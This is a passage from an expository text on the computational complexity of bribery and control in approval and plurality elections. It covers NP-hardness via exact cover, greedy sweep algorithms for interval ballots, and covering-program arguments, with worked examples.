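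Trying every group of k voters takes polynomial time if k is fixed, but the work grows quickly with k. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose five voters from 5,000. The problem is also manageable when there are few candidates. With five candidates there are only 32 possible ballots, so the briber only has to decide how many voters to bribe from each group with identical ballots. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to voters with different prices. The running time may rise steeply with the number of candidates, but for any fixed number it is polynomial, with the same exponent whatever that number is. Hard cases therefore need many candidates as well as many bribes.

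### The reduction from exact cover

The hardness proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. The input is 3t elements and a list of m sets, each containing three of the elements. The question is whether some t of the sets together contain every element exactly once. Suppose the elements are the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Here t is 2 and m is 4, and the first two sets form an exact cover.

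Faliszewski and colleagues turn any such input into an election whose candidates are the elements and p. The briber may bribe t voters, and there are three kinds of voter:

- For each set on the list, one voter approves exactly the three elements in the set.
- For each element, enough padding voters approve only that element to bring its total to m + 1 approvals.
- Another m − t voters approve only p.

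The example produces an election with 24 voters where p has 2 approvals and every rival has 5. The table shows how two pairs of bribes change the scores.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the four set voters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Approvals from all other voters | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total before any bribes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
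| After bribing {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After bribing {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 6} | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The first pair produces a seven-way tie, which counts as a success. The second pair takes two approvals from candidate 2 but none from candidate 5, who still beats p.

The proof has to show that the bribery succeeds exactly when there is an exact cover. If a cover exists, the briber bribes the t voters whose sets form it. Each element then loses one approval and falls to m, while p gains t approvals and rises from m − t to m. All the candidates therefore tie.

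Conversely, suppose that t bribes succeed. Since p ends with at most m approvals and each of the 3t elements starts with m + 1, every element must lose at least one approval. No voter approves more than three elements, so t bribes can remove at most 3t approvals from the elements. For every element to lose one, each bribed voter must approve three elements, and no two bribed voters can approve the same element. The bribed voters are therefore all set voters, and their sets form an exact cover.

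The election has 3t + 1 candidates and 3t(m + 1) − m − t voters, so a computer can write it out in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for approval bribery would therefore solve exact cover quickly. The bribery problem is in NP, because anyone can quickly check a proposed list of bribes by changing those ballots and recounting.

### Incomparable voters

The difficulty comes from what Brandt and colleagues call incomparability. If one voter's ballot contains every rival on another's, and neither voter approves p, the briber can safely prefer the first. But two voters are incomparable if each approves a rival with a surplus whom the other does not. In the example, bribing the voter who approves {1, 4, 5} helps against candidate 1, while bribing the voter who approves {4, 5, 6} helps against candidate 6. Both bribes take one approval from each of three rivals, and all the rivals have the same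 score, so the briber can't tell from either ballot alone which bribe is better.

The briber discovers a wrong choice only later. If the briber starts with {1, 4, 5}, candidates 2, 3 and 6 still have to lose an approval each, and no voter approves all three. With four set voters, the briber can easily go back and try again, but with hundreds there are too many combinations to try.

Incomparability matters because the briber buys whole ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues also considered a briber who pays for each approval added or removed, and showed that this problem can be solved in polynomial time. Removing an approval from one rival has no effect on the others, so there are no bundles to compare. For any target score, the briber can work out separately how many approvals to add for p and how many to remove from each rival, then choose the cheapest target. In the example, the best plan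 is to add p to three ballots and leave the rivals at 5 approvals.

### Why the proof does not cover interval ballots

No axis makes all four set ballots in the example contiguous. On any axis, one of the candidates 1, 2 and 4 lies between the other two. If it is 1, the ballot {2, 4, 6} has a gap. If it is 2, {1, 4, 5} has a gap, and if it is 4, {1, 2, 3} has a gap.

Some lists of sets do fit an axis, but they are easy to solve. If we number the elements in the order of such an axis, every set on the list consists of three consecutive numbers. The only set that can cover element 1 is {1, 2, 3}. Element 4 then needs {4, 5, 6}, because any other set containing it would overlap the first. The only possible exact cover therefore takes the elements three at a time from left to right, and a computer only has to check whether all those sets are on the list.

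With the reduction, a fast bribery algorithm that works only on interval ballots would solve exact cover quickly only for lists that fit an axis. Exact cover was already easy for those lists, so such an algorithm could exist even if P and NP are different.

This does not prove that bribery with interval ballots is easy, since a different reduction might use only interval ballots. Manipulation by weighted coalitions, discussed earlier, can stay hard even when voters are single-peaked. Interval ballots can also be incomparable. In an example from Brandt and colleagues with 100 candidates in a row, one voter approves candidates 30 to 55 and another approves 40 to 80. An efficient algorithm has to find an order of decisions in which such differences don't matter, and an axis makes it possible to find one.

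### Does worst-case hardness protect elections?

Even for arbitrary ballots, an NP-completeness proof may offer little protection, because the cases that arise in practice may be easy. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), a survey of research on manipulation, describes simple algorithms that usually find a successful attack. It also reports that, under scoring rules and many others, a coalition can almost always succeed if it is much larger than the square root of the number of other voters, and almost always fails if it is much smaller. Walsh (2010) looked for hard cases experimentally in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, and the results made him more doubtful that complexity is a barrier at all.

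Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) study elections with random ballots in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. They assume that each voter ranks three candidates at random, independently of the other voters, and then replace one randomly chosen voter's ballot with a new random ranking. Unless the voting rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never elects one of the candidates, the chance that this voter prefers the new outcome is at least a constant divided by the number of voters. A single voter can try all six rankings of three candidates, so the theorem does not by itself overcome any computational barrier.

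Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike. They conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. Their guaranteed minimum chance that random ballots allow a manipulation is tiny, less than 1 in 10²⁸ for 100 voters and four candidates, although the true chance may be much higher. But this minimum shrinks only polynomially as the election grows, so manipulable elections cannot become exponentially rare.

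Brandt and colleagues object that real voters do not choose their rankings independently and at random. They consider single-peaked preferences a far more reasonable model in most settings. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and add that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently. Random ballots are also hard to replace because, according to the 2006 bribery paper, realistic distributions are seldom simple enough to study. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case analysis as a necessary first step, since there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it is in P.

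Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that NP-hardness does not necessarily protect an election, because a suboptimal attack may be acceptable in practice. They studied organisers who add or delete voters under approval voting. With m candidates, a polynomial-time algorithm can keep the number of voters added or deleted within a factor on the order of ln m of the minimum, and no such algorithm can achieve a better order of growth unless P equals NP. For 20 candidates, ln m is about 3.

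For approval bribery without prices or weights, a crude method does better than this. Suppose the leader is g approvals ahead of p. Each bribe closes this gap by at most two, one for p's gain and one for the leader's loss, so the briber needs at least g/2 bribes. Bribing any g voters who do not approve p to add p to their approvals always works, because it raises p to the leader's old score, which no rival can exceed. There are always enough such voters, since at least g people approve the leader but not p. This method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum number of bribes.

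In the elections built from exact cover, the gap is t + 1, so a briber can succeed by bribing any t + 1 voters who do not approve p. In the example, any three of the 22 such voters will do. The reduction shows that it is hard to decide whether t bribes are enough, even though t + 1 certainly are.

In reply to the argument from approximation, Brandt and colleagues argue that a campaign manager may not be able to afford a wasteful plan and would want to know the smallest number of votes that brings victory. They make this point about adding voters, but it also applies to bribery. A briber who can pay only 2,000 people gains little from a plan that requires 4,000 bribes when 2,000 well-chosen ones would be enough.

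Some of the hardness may also come from treating voters as indivisible. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, model the electorate as a continuous mass, so an attacker can bribe any fraction of the voters of a given type. Several NP-hard attacks on ranked elections then become solvable in polynomial time, including bribery with prices under every scoring rule. Others remain hard, such as bribery under Borda when the price depends on which candidates the voter must swap. The exact-cover reduction for approval voting also depends on indivisible voters, because each set corresponds to one voter and the briber cannot buy half a ballot.

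## Bribing approval voters when ballots are intervals

When all ballots are intervals, a briber can deal with the rivals one at a time, from the ends of the axis inwards, and never has to undo a choice. Brandt and colleagues announced such a polynomial-time algorithm in 2010 and gave the full proof in their 2015 journal article. The algorithm resembles the museum's method for hiring guards, except that a rival with a surplus of 3 is like an hour that needs three guards.

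In their example with 100 candidates, the preferred candidate p is number 25, 3,000 of the 5,000 voters do not approve p, and the briber can bribe 2,009 voters. Suppose that candidate 93 is the rival furthest to the right with a positive surplus, and that this surplus is 3. The briber must then bribe at least three voters who approve candidate 93. Of the voters available, the briber chooses the three whose ballots reach furthest to the left. It doesn't matter where their ballots end to the right of 93, because no candidate there has a positive surplus.

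### The algorithm

The input consists of the axis, the ballots, the preferred candidate p and the limit k. Every bribed voter ends up approving only p.

1. Count the voters who do not approve p. If there are at most k of them, bribe them all and stop. Everyone then approves p, so no rival can be ahead.
2. Otherwise, add k to p's current score to get p's final score. Subtract this from each rival's current score to get the rival's surplus.
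3. Find the rival furthest to the right of p with a positive surplus. If there is none, go to step 6.
4. Look at the unbribed voters who approve this rival but not p. Bribe as many of them as the surplus requires, choosing those whose ballots reach furthest towards p.
5. For each new bribe, lower the surplus of every rival on the voter's old ballot by one. Return to step 3.
6. Do the same on the left side of p, starting from the leftmost rival with a positive surplus.
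7. Compare the number of bribes so far with k. If it is larger than k, the attack is impossible. If it is smaller, spend the spare bribes on any other voters who do not approve p.

The briber must use the spare bribes, because p's final score in step 2 already includes k new approvals. Step 4 always has enough voters to bribe, since a rival with a surplus of n starts with n + k more approvals than p, and so at least n + k voters approve the rival and not p. The attack therefore fails only if it needs too many bribes.

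### A worked example

Suppose that 16 voters cast these ballots on the axis a, b, p, c, d, e:

| Ballot | {a, b} | {b} | {p} | {c, d, e} | {d, e} | {d} | {e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Candidates b, d and e lead with 6 approvals each, and p has 3. With k = 2, p will finish with 5, so b, d and e each have a surplus of 1.

The sweep starts at e, the outermost rival on the right with a surplus. Six voters approve e, and the two who approve {c, d, e} reach furthest towards p. The briber bribes one of them, which removes the surplus of both e and d. On the left, a has no surplus, so the sweep starts at b. The ballots {a, b} and {b} reach equally far towards p, so the briber may choose either.

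| | a | b | p | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals before any bribes | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Surplus when k = 2 | −2 | 1 | | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals after bribing a {c, d, e} voter | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Approvals after also bribing a {b} voter | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The election ends in a four-way tie, which counts as a success. If the briber had started with the voter who approves only e, candidate d would still have had 6 approvals. The briber would then have needed a second bribe on the right to remove d's surplus, for a total of three including the one on the left.

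Bribing a {d, e} voter would have worked as well as bribing a {c, d, e} voter, because c is no threat. Step 4 picks the longer ballot because doing so is never worse. If a 17th voter approved only d, then d would have a surplus of 2. The sweep would have to stop at d as well as at e, and the two sides together would need three bribes.

In the original election with 16 voters, the number of bribes that the sweep needs falls quickly as k rises:

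| k | Final score of p | Surplus of b, d and e | Bribes on the left | Bribes on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Fails |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Succeeds |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Succeeds |

The sweep needs four bribes when k = 1, but the briber has only one. With k = 3, no rival has a surplus, so all three bribes are spare and can go to any three voters who do not approve p. The crude method does the same, since it bribes as many voters as the leader's margin over p.

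### Why the choices are safe

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the option that looks best at each step and never undoes a choice. Greedy methods often fail, so this one needs a proof that it works. The standard technique is an exchange argument, which takes any successful plan and replaces its voters one by one with the algorithm's choices, showing that the plan still succeeds after each swap.

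Assume more than k voters do not approve p, since step 1 deals with the other case. Call a set of voters sufficient if it has at most k members, none of them approves p, and bribing them removes every surplus. Suppose some sufficient set S contains everyone the briber has bribed so far. Let r be the rival the briber is now dealing with, and let v be the next voter the algorithm picks.

If v belongs to S, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, because r still has a surplus, S must contain another unbribed voter, w, who approves r. Replace w with v in S. The new set is the same size, and it still removes every surplus:

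- The rivals further from p than r, on the same side, are no threat. Either they never had a surplus or earlier bribes removed it, and those bribes are still in the set.
- For r and the rivals between r and p, v is at least as useful as w. The ballot of v reaches at least as far towards p and has no gaps, so v approves all of these rivals whom w approves.
- On the other side of p, nothing changes. Both voters approve r and not p, so neither approves anyone there.

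Before the first bribe, the set of bribed voters is empty, so every sufficient set contains it. If a sufficient set exists, repeating the swap therefore leads to one that contains every voter chosen in the sweep, so the sweep chooses at most k voters. Hence, if the sweep needs more than k bribes, no sufficient set exists. If it needs k or fewer, the spare bribes bring p up to the final score, and p wins or ties.

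The argument uses contiguity in two places. First, reach is a reliable guide only when ballots have no gaps. A voter who approves c and e but not d reaches as far towards p as one who approves {c, d, e}, but bribing the first voter does not reduce d's approvals. Second, without contiguity a voter could approve only b and e, and comparing ballots by how far they reach on the right would miss this ballot's value on the left.

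The third point in the proof also means that the briber can treat the two sides of p as separate problems that share only the limit k. For a given k, let L and R be the smallest numbers of bribes that remove all surpluses on the left and on the right. The attack succeeds exactly when L + R ≤ k, and the briber can start with either side.

### Running time

With m candidates and n voters, reading the ballots takes on the order of mn steps. After that, the algorithm needs only the number of voters who cast each interval ballot that omits p. It moves along the axis from right to left, keeping a tally of the unbribed voters who approve the current rival, sorted by the left ends of their ballots. At each rival, it adds the voters whose ballots have their right end there, then bribes as many voters in the tally as required, starting with those whose ballots reach furthest left. It updates the surpluses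 using a similar tally of bribed voters.

Each tally has at most m entries and there are fewer than m rivals, so the sweep takes on the order of m² steps, or at most a few thousand with 20 candidates. The algorithm can also process bribes to identical voters in bulk, so a larger electorate mainly increases the time needed to count ballots.

A briber usually wants the smallest number of bribes, k, that works. Extra bribes do no harm, so every larger k works too. The briber can therefore use binary search, which halves the range of possible answers after each run. With 10,000 voters, this takes at most 14 runs, and the computer needs to read the ballots only once.

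### A covering program

Linear programming also explains why the problem is easy. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on weighted sums of the same unknowns. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time if the unknowns may be fractions, but the task is NP-hard in general if they must be whole numbers.

For each voter v who does not approve p, let xᵥ be 1 if the briber bribes v and 0 if not. Let nᵣ be the surplus of rival r for a given k. The smallest number of bribes that removes every surplus is the solution to this program:

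minimise the sum of xᵥ over all voters v who do not approve p,

subject to: for every rival r, the sum of xᵥ over those of them who approve r is at least nᵣ.

This is a covering program because the bribes have to cover every rival's surplus. The attack succeeds exactly when the program's minimum is at most k. The table below shows the constraints for the worked example with k = 2, with one column for each kind of ballot.

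| Rival | {a, b} | {b} | {c, d, e} | {d, e} | {d} | {e} | Bribes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows follow the axis, so the 1s in each column are consecutive, which is the same property that the test for an axis checks. *The Complexity of Manipulative Actions in Single-Peaked Societies*, a textbook chapter by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, describes that test using a table whose columns are the ballots. The table also shows the separation between the two sides, since no column has 1s both above and below where p would be.

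The linear relaxation of this program allows xᵥ to be any number from 0 to 1, as if the briber could buy part of a ballot. Relaxing a program like this can lower the minimum, but when the 1s in each column are consecutive, at least one optimal solution consists of whole numbers.

The possible solutions form a region with flat sides, and at least one of its corners is a best solution. At a corner, some of the unknowns equal 0 or 1, and the others solve a square system of equations taken from the rows of the table. Cramer's rule gives each of these other values as a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is a whole number because all the entries are, so the value is also a whole number if the denominator is 1 or −1.

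The lower determinant is always 1 or −1. In any square part of the table, the 1s in each column are still consecutive, because leaving out rows or columns doesn't separate them. Subtracting from each row the row below it doesn't change the determinant, and it leaves each column with at most one 1, at most one −1, and zeros elsewhere. If every column has both a 1 and a −1, the rows add up to zero, so the determinant is 0. Otherwise some column has at most one nonzero entry. If that column is all zeros, the determinant is 0. If it has one nonzero entry, the determinant is, up to sign, that of a smaller table whose columns also have at most one 1 and at most one −1. Repeating this shows that the determinant of any square part is 0, 1 or −1. At a corner the equations have a single solution, so the lower determinant can't be 0.

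The three ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} fit no axis and lack this property. Suppose each of the three rivals has a surplus of 1. Buying half of each ballot would remove all the surpluses with a total of 1.5 bribes, but a briber who has to buy whole ballots needs two. Halves can appear because the determinant of this table is 2 or −2, depending on the order of the columns. With interval ballots and a fixed k, buying half ballots would not reduce the number of bribes needed.

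The table also makes it easy to prove that a plan uses the fewest possible bribes. In the worked example with k = 1, b and e must each lose two approvals. No voter in the table approves both, so the briber needs at least four bribes.

### Bribery that wins p no new approvals

A briber may want to avoid attention by not directly adding support for the preferred candidate p. Brandt and colleagues define two versions of this restriction for approval voting. In negative bribery, a bribed voter may approve p only if they already did before the bribe. In strongly negative bribery, no bribed voter may approve p after the bribe. Both problems are NP-complete for arbitrary approval sets but solvable in polynomial time for interval ballots.

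The hardness proof uses the reduction from exact cover with one number changed. Because the briber cannot add approvals, p starts with m approvals instead of m − t, where m is the number of sets on the list and t is the number of bribes. The rest of the counting argument stays the same. Voters who approve p approve nobody else in this election, so bribing them is useless and the same proof works for both versions.

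For interval ballots, the strongly negative version needs only small changes to the sweep. Bribing a supporter of p is pointless, since p loses an approval and no rival loses more than one. The best ballot for any other bribed voter is the empty one. The score of p therefore stays the same, and a rival's surplus is the number of approvals by which it currently leads p. The limit k no longer affects the surpluses, and the briber need not use spare bribes.

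In the worked example, b, d and e are each 3 approvals ahead of p. An ordinary briber needs only two bribes, while a strongly negative briber needs six, three on the left and three on the right. Each strongly negative bribe closes the gap between p and a rival by at most one approval instead of two.

In negative bribery, bribing a supporter of p to approve only p can help. Like emptying the ballot of a voter who does not approve p, this leaves p's score unchanged and removes an approval from every rival on the old ballot, so the briber can treat both kinds of voter alike. Brandt and colleagues use the same sweep, but also consider supporters of p when choosing whom to bribe.

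The two sides of p are then no longer separate, because a supporter's ballot can contain rivals on both sides. Suppose that one of the three voters who approve only p instead approves {b, p, c, d, e}. Candidates b, d and e are now 4 approvals ahead of p. Without bribing this voter, the briber needs four bribes on each side, or eight in total. Bribing this voter to approve only p reduces all three leads to 3, so three more bribes on each side are enough, for a total of seven.

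The sweep finds this plan as long as it measures how far ballots reach along the whole axis instead of stopping at p. On the right, the briber starts at e and takes the ballot that reaches furthest left, which is the one that extends past p to b. The exchange argument still works because, if two ballots without gaps both contain the current rival, the one that reaches further left includes every candidate to the left of that rival that the other includes, even those beyond p. By the time the sweep starts from the left end, no rival on the right has a surplus, so it no longer matters how the ballots differ on the right.

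### Changes to the model that make no difference

Brandt and colleagues state that ordinary, negative and strongly negative bribery all remain solvable in polynomial time under several changes to the standard model. One change requires p to be the sole winner. Each rival must then finish at least one approval behind p, so every surplus rises by one. In the worked example, p needs three bribes to win alone. The sweep needs four bribes when k = 2, but only two when k = 3, leaving one spare.

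This condition creates one special case in ordinary bribery. If every voter approves both p and some rival, bribing any one voter to approve only p makes p the sole winner. In strongly negative bribery, the briber cannot make p the sole winner in some elections. If all of p's supporters also approve a certain rival, the briber can never put p ahead of that rival, no matter how many voters can be bribed.

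The results also hold if there is no official axis and the final ballots only need to fit some axis. We can find an axis with a PQ-tree and run the sweep on it. Every valid axis gives the same answer because the bribed voters end up approving only p or nobody, and those ballots fit every axis. The briber therefore gains nothing from ballots that do not fit the axis, so it does not matter whether the authorities reject them.

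Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) proved in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* that all three kinds of bribery also remain tractable with a limited number of mavericks.

### Voters with individual prices

No published theorem appears to settle whether approval bribery is easy when ballots are intervals and each voter has their own price. Brandt and colleagues define such prices but use them only for rules with ranked ballots. The textbook chapter by Hemaspaandra and colleagues lists the same three results for approval voting, none of which involves prices.

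*Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for bribery under approval voting when a voter's price depends on the change the briber requests. The algorithm does not cover voters who charge one price for the whole ballot. That problem is NP-complete for arbitrary approval sets, even if all the prices are equal. *The complexity of priced control in elections* (Miąsko and Faliszewski, 2015) shows that prices do not make control by adding or deleting voters or candidates computationally harder under approval voting.

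Prices undermine the sweep because a ballot that reaches further towards p may cost more to change, so the briber has to weigh reach against price. It may be worth bribing a cheap supporter of p who also approves strong rivals. The budget also no longer determines how many voters the briber can pay, so p's final score is unknown at the start.

The covering program avoids these problems for negative and strongly negative bribery, because the score of p never changes and the surpluses are therefore known from the start. The only change is to minimise the total price of the bribes instead of their number. The table of constraints still has consecutive 1s in every column, so some best solution consists of whole numbers, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

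The proof does not extend directly to ordinary bribery with prices. One could try every possible number of bribes and look for the cheapest plan with at least that many, but this constraint adds a row of 1s across the whole table, and the best solution may then involve fractions. Suppose that the briber must pay at least two voters, and that the neighbouring rivals c, d and e each have a surplus of 1. Three voters approve only c, only d and only e respectively, and charge 2 each. A fourth approves all three rivals and charges 4, and all other voters are too expensive. Bribing half of each of these four voters would meet every requirement at a cost of 5, but the cheapest plan with whole ballots costs 6. This example does not show that the priced problem is hard.

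If voters have weights as well as prices, ordinary bribery is NP-hard even with interval ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues note that the corresponding problem for plurality remains NP-complete when voters are single-peaked, and a simple argument covers approval voting. Suppose p has one rival, whom every voter approves, each voter's price equals their weight, and the budget is half the total weight. To tie, p needs voters with at least half the total weight, and the briber can afford no more than that. The bribery therefore succeeds exactly when some group of voters has half the total weight, which is the same number-splitting problem that makes manipulation by weighted coalitions hard. With only two candidates, every ballot is an interval, so restricting ballots to intervals doesn't make the problem easier.

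## Adding or removing voters and candidates

Faliszewski and colleagues consider ten control problems for approval voting. The organiser may add voters, delete voters, delete candidates, or add candidates with or without a limit on their number, aiming either to make p the sole winner or to stop someone from winning. For arbitrary ballots, only adding voters and deleting voters to make p the sole winner are NP-hard. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time when every ballot is an interval.

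Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, explain most of the easy cases. A candidate's number of approvals doesn't depend on who else is running, so adding a candidate can never help an existing one win. To elect a candidate p by deleting others, the organiser removes every rival with at least as many approvals as p. Adding or removing voters to stop a candidate from winning is easy because only one rival has to catch up, and the organiser can try each rival in turn. To elect p this way, the organiser must put p ahead of all the rivals at once.

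The next table shows how hard it is to make p the sole winner under three rules. Condorcet voting elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head, or nobody if no candidate does. "Hard" means NP-complete, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and an arrow shows how the difficulty changes when the ballots fit an axis.

| Attack | Approval | Plurality | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | hard → easy | easy | hard → easy |
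| Deleting voters | hard → easy | easy | hard → easy |
| Adding candidates | impossible | hard → easy | impossible |
| Deleting candidates | easy | hard → easy | easy |

As Brandt and colleagues note, a control problem that is easy for arbitrary ballots stays easy for single-peaked ones. The organiser does not write any ballots, so the restriction does not limit what the organiser can do.

### Adding voters

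The organiser knows the ballots of some unregistered voters and may add up to k of them. Adding voters who do not approve p does not help p. Each of the others gives one approval to p and one to every other candidate on their ballot, so p gains on the rivals the ballot omits, and its margin over the rest stays the same. In bribery, by contrast, a ballot is worth buying for the rivals it contains.

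An interval ballot that contains p omits everyone beyond either end of the interval. Two such ballots can still be incomparable. On the axis a, b, p, c, d, e, for example, the ballot {b, p} helps p more than {p, c, d} does against c and d, but less against b. Unlike in ordinary bribery, the two sides of p are not separate problems, because one ballot can affect rivals on both sides.

The algorithm focuses on what Faliszewski and colleagues call dangerous rivals. Moving right from p, the first dangerous rival is the nearest candidate with at least as many approvals as p. After that, each candidate with more approvals than the previous dangerous rival is also dangerous. The organiser can ignore everybody else on that side. A rival with fewer approvals than p will stay behind p. A rival who is farther out than a dangerous one, and has no more approvals, can never overtake it, because any added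 ballot that contains the outer rival also contains the inner one.

1. Discard the unregistered voters who do not approve p.
2. Find the nearest dangerous rival to the right of p. If there is none, go to step 5.
3. Collect the remaining ballots that end before this rival. Add them one at a time until p is ahead, starting with those that reach least far to the left of p.
4. Update the scores and return to step 2.
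5. Do the same on the left side of p.

If the ballots in step 3 run out, or the organiser has to add more than k voters, the attack is impossible.

Suppose 35 registered voters each approve one candidate, which gives the scores in the first row of the table below. Of ten unregistered people, one approves {b, p}, three approve {a, b, p}, four approve {p, c, d} and two approve {d, e}. The organiser may add four of the ten.

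| | a | b | p | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters only | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| After adding {b, p} and one {a, b, p} | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| After also adding two {p, c, d} | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The organiser discards the two {d, e} voters. On the right, c and e are dangerous, but d is not, because d is beyond c and has fewer approvals. To get ahead of c, p needs two ballots that end before c. The organiser adds {b, p} first because it does not help a, and then one {a, b, p}. Next, p needs two more approvals to get ahead of e. The {p, c, d} ballots extend least far to the left, so the organiser adds two of them. This also puts p ahead of a, who was dangerous at the start, so the attack succeeds with four voters. Three voters could at best tie p with e, since p starts three approvals behind e and gains at most one from each new voter.

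The organiser's choice of {b, p} in the first step matters because with two {a, b, p} ballots instead, a would tie with p on 9.

### Why the organiser works outwards from p

Beating e, the strongest rival at the far end, does not guarantee beating everyone in between. If the organiser in the example started with e, they would add all four {p, c, d} voters. This would lift p to 9, ahead of e on 8, but c would rise to 10. The organiser would then need two more voters to get p ahead of c, or six in total. Faliszewski and colleagues warn of this mistake with their own example, in which six new voters lift p from 2 approvals to 8, past a distant rival on 7, while a nearer rival rises from 3 to 9.

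Working outwards avoids this problem. Every ballot that ends before the nearest dangerous rival on the right also omits all the rivals further right, so these ballots are equally useful against all of them. The only difference that still matters is how far left they reach.

An exchange argument like the one for bribery proves that the algorithm's choices are safe. Suppose that some successful plan includes everyone the organiser has added so far, but not the algorithm's next choice, v. Let r be the rival the organiser is dealing with. Since p still has to gain on r, the plan must include another voter, w, whose ballot also ends before r. Replace w with v. Neither ballot contains r or anyone further right, and the rivals between p and r are already behind p and cannot catch up. On the left, v approves only candidates whom w also approves. The new plan therefore also succeeds, and repeating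 the swap produces a successful plan that matches the algorithm's choices.

Once p is ahead of everyone on the right, it no longer matters how far right the added ballots extend. The organiser can then add any ballots that approve p but not the nearest dangerous rival on the left, since these ballots also omit everyone further left.

### Deleting voters

Deleting a voter who does not approve p has the same effect on the scores as emptying that voter's ballot. The problem is therefore the same as strongly negative bribery, in which no bribed voter may approve p. In the 16-voter election used to illustrate the bribery sweep, p needs eight deletions to become the sole winner.

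Faliszewski and colleagues again work outwards from p, but they choose the ballots differently. Among the ballots that contain the nearest dangerous rival but not p, the organiser deletes those that reach furthest from p, because deleting them does most to weaken the rivals still to be dealt with. The organiser could also work inwards, as the bribery sweep does, and delete the ballots that reach furthest towards p. Either direction works because deleting a ballot lowers the scores of the rivals on it, who form one block on one side of p.

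The organiser can no longer safely ignore a weaker rival d just because another rival c is nearer to p. Deleting a voter who approves only c lowers c's count but not d's, so d may still be ahead of p when c is not. After each step, the organiser therefore has to look for the next rival with at least as many approvals as p.

An organiser may also add some voters and delete others in the same attack. Faliszewski and colleagues remark in their 2011 paper on nearly single-peaked electorates that this combined problem can also be solved in polynomial time, even with a small number of mavericks.

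This kind of control remains hard under some rules even when ballots are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report a 2017 result by Yang that deleting voters to elect p under Borda is still hard for single-peaked rankings. The same problem is easy for single-caved rankings, in which a voter's liking for candidates falls to a low point along the axis and then rises.

### Plurality and the two neighbours

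Under plurality, controlling an election by adding or deleting candidates is computationally hard when voters can rank candidates in any order, because a deleted candidate's votes may go to any of the others and an added candidate may take votes from all of them.

With single-peaked rankings, the plurality score of a candidate c depends only on the nearest running candidate on each side. If a voter's favourite is to the left of c, the voter also prefers c's left neighbour to c, because the voter's preference falls from the favourite towards c. The same holds on the right. The voters who put c first are therefore exactly those who prefer c to both neighbours, so adding or deleting a candidate changes the scores of at most two others.

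In the seven-voter election from the first section, c gains no votes if only e withdraws, because e's two votes go to d. The organiser has to remove d as well.

To elect p by deleting candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues try every pair of neighbours that p could end up with. For each pair, the organiser deletes everyone between these neighbours and p, which determines p's score. The organiser must then delete any rival with at least as many votes as p, because further deletions never lower a remaining candidate's score. Each deletion may raise another rival's score, so the organiser repeats this step until no such rival is left. With m candidates there are at most about m² pairs, and the attack succeeds if one of them requires no more than k deletions.

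Adding candidates takes more planning because a newcomer can draw votes away from a strong rival but may also take votes from p or become too strong. The algorithm again begins by choosing p's final neighbours, who may be old or new candidates, as long as no old candidate stands between them and p. This choice determines p's score and allows the two sides to be handled separately. Let b be one vote less than p's score. On each side, the organiser needs the fewest newcomers that leave nobody with more than b votes.

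Dynamic programming solves this problem by building up answers from those to smaller problems and storing them in a table. Let f(y, z) be the smallest number of newcomers, counting up to and including z, for which y and z are neighbours and everyone up to and including y has at most b votes. To find it, the algorithm tries each candidate x who could be the neighbour of y on the other side:

f(y, z) = the minimum of f(x, y) over all suitable x, plus 1 if z is a newcomer.

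A candidate x is suitable if y gets at most b votes when standing between x and z. If an old candidate stands between y and z, then y and z cannot be neighbours, so f(y, z) is infinite. The recurrence is correct because the score of y depends only on its neighbours x and z. Once y and z are fixed as neighbours, the candidates before y cannot affect the scores of z or anyone beyond it. At the end of the axis, the algorithm also checks the last candidate's score.

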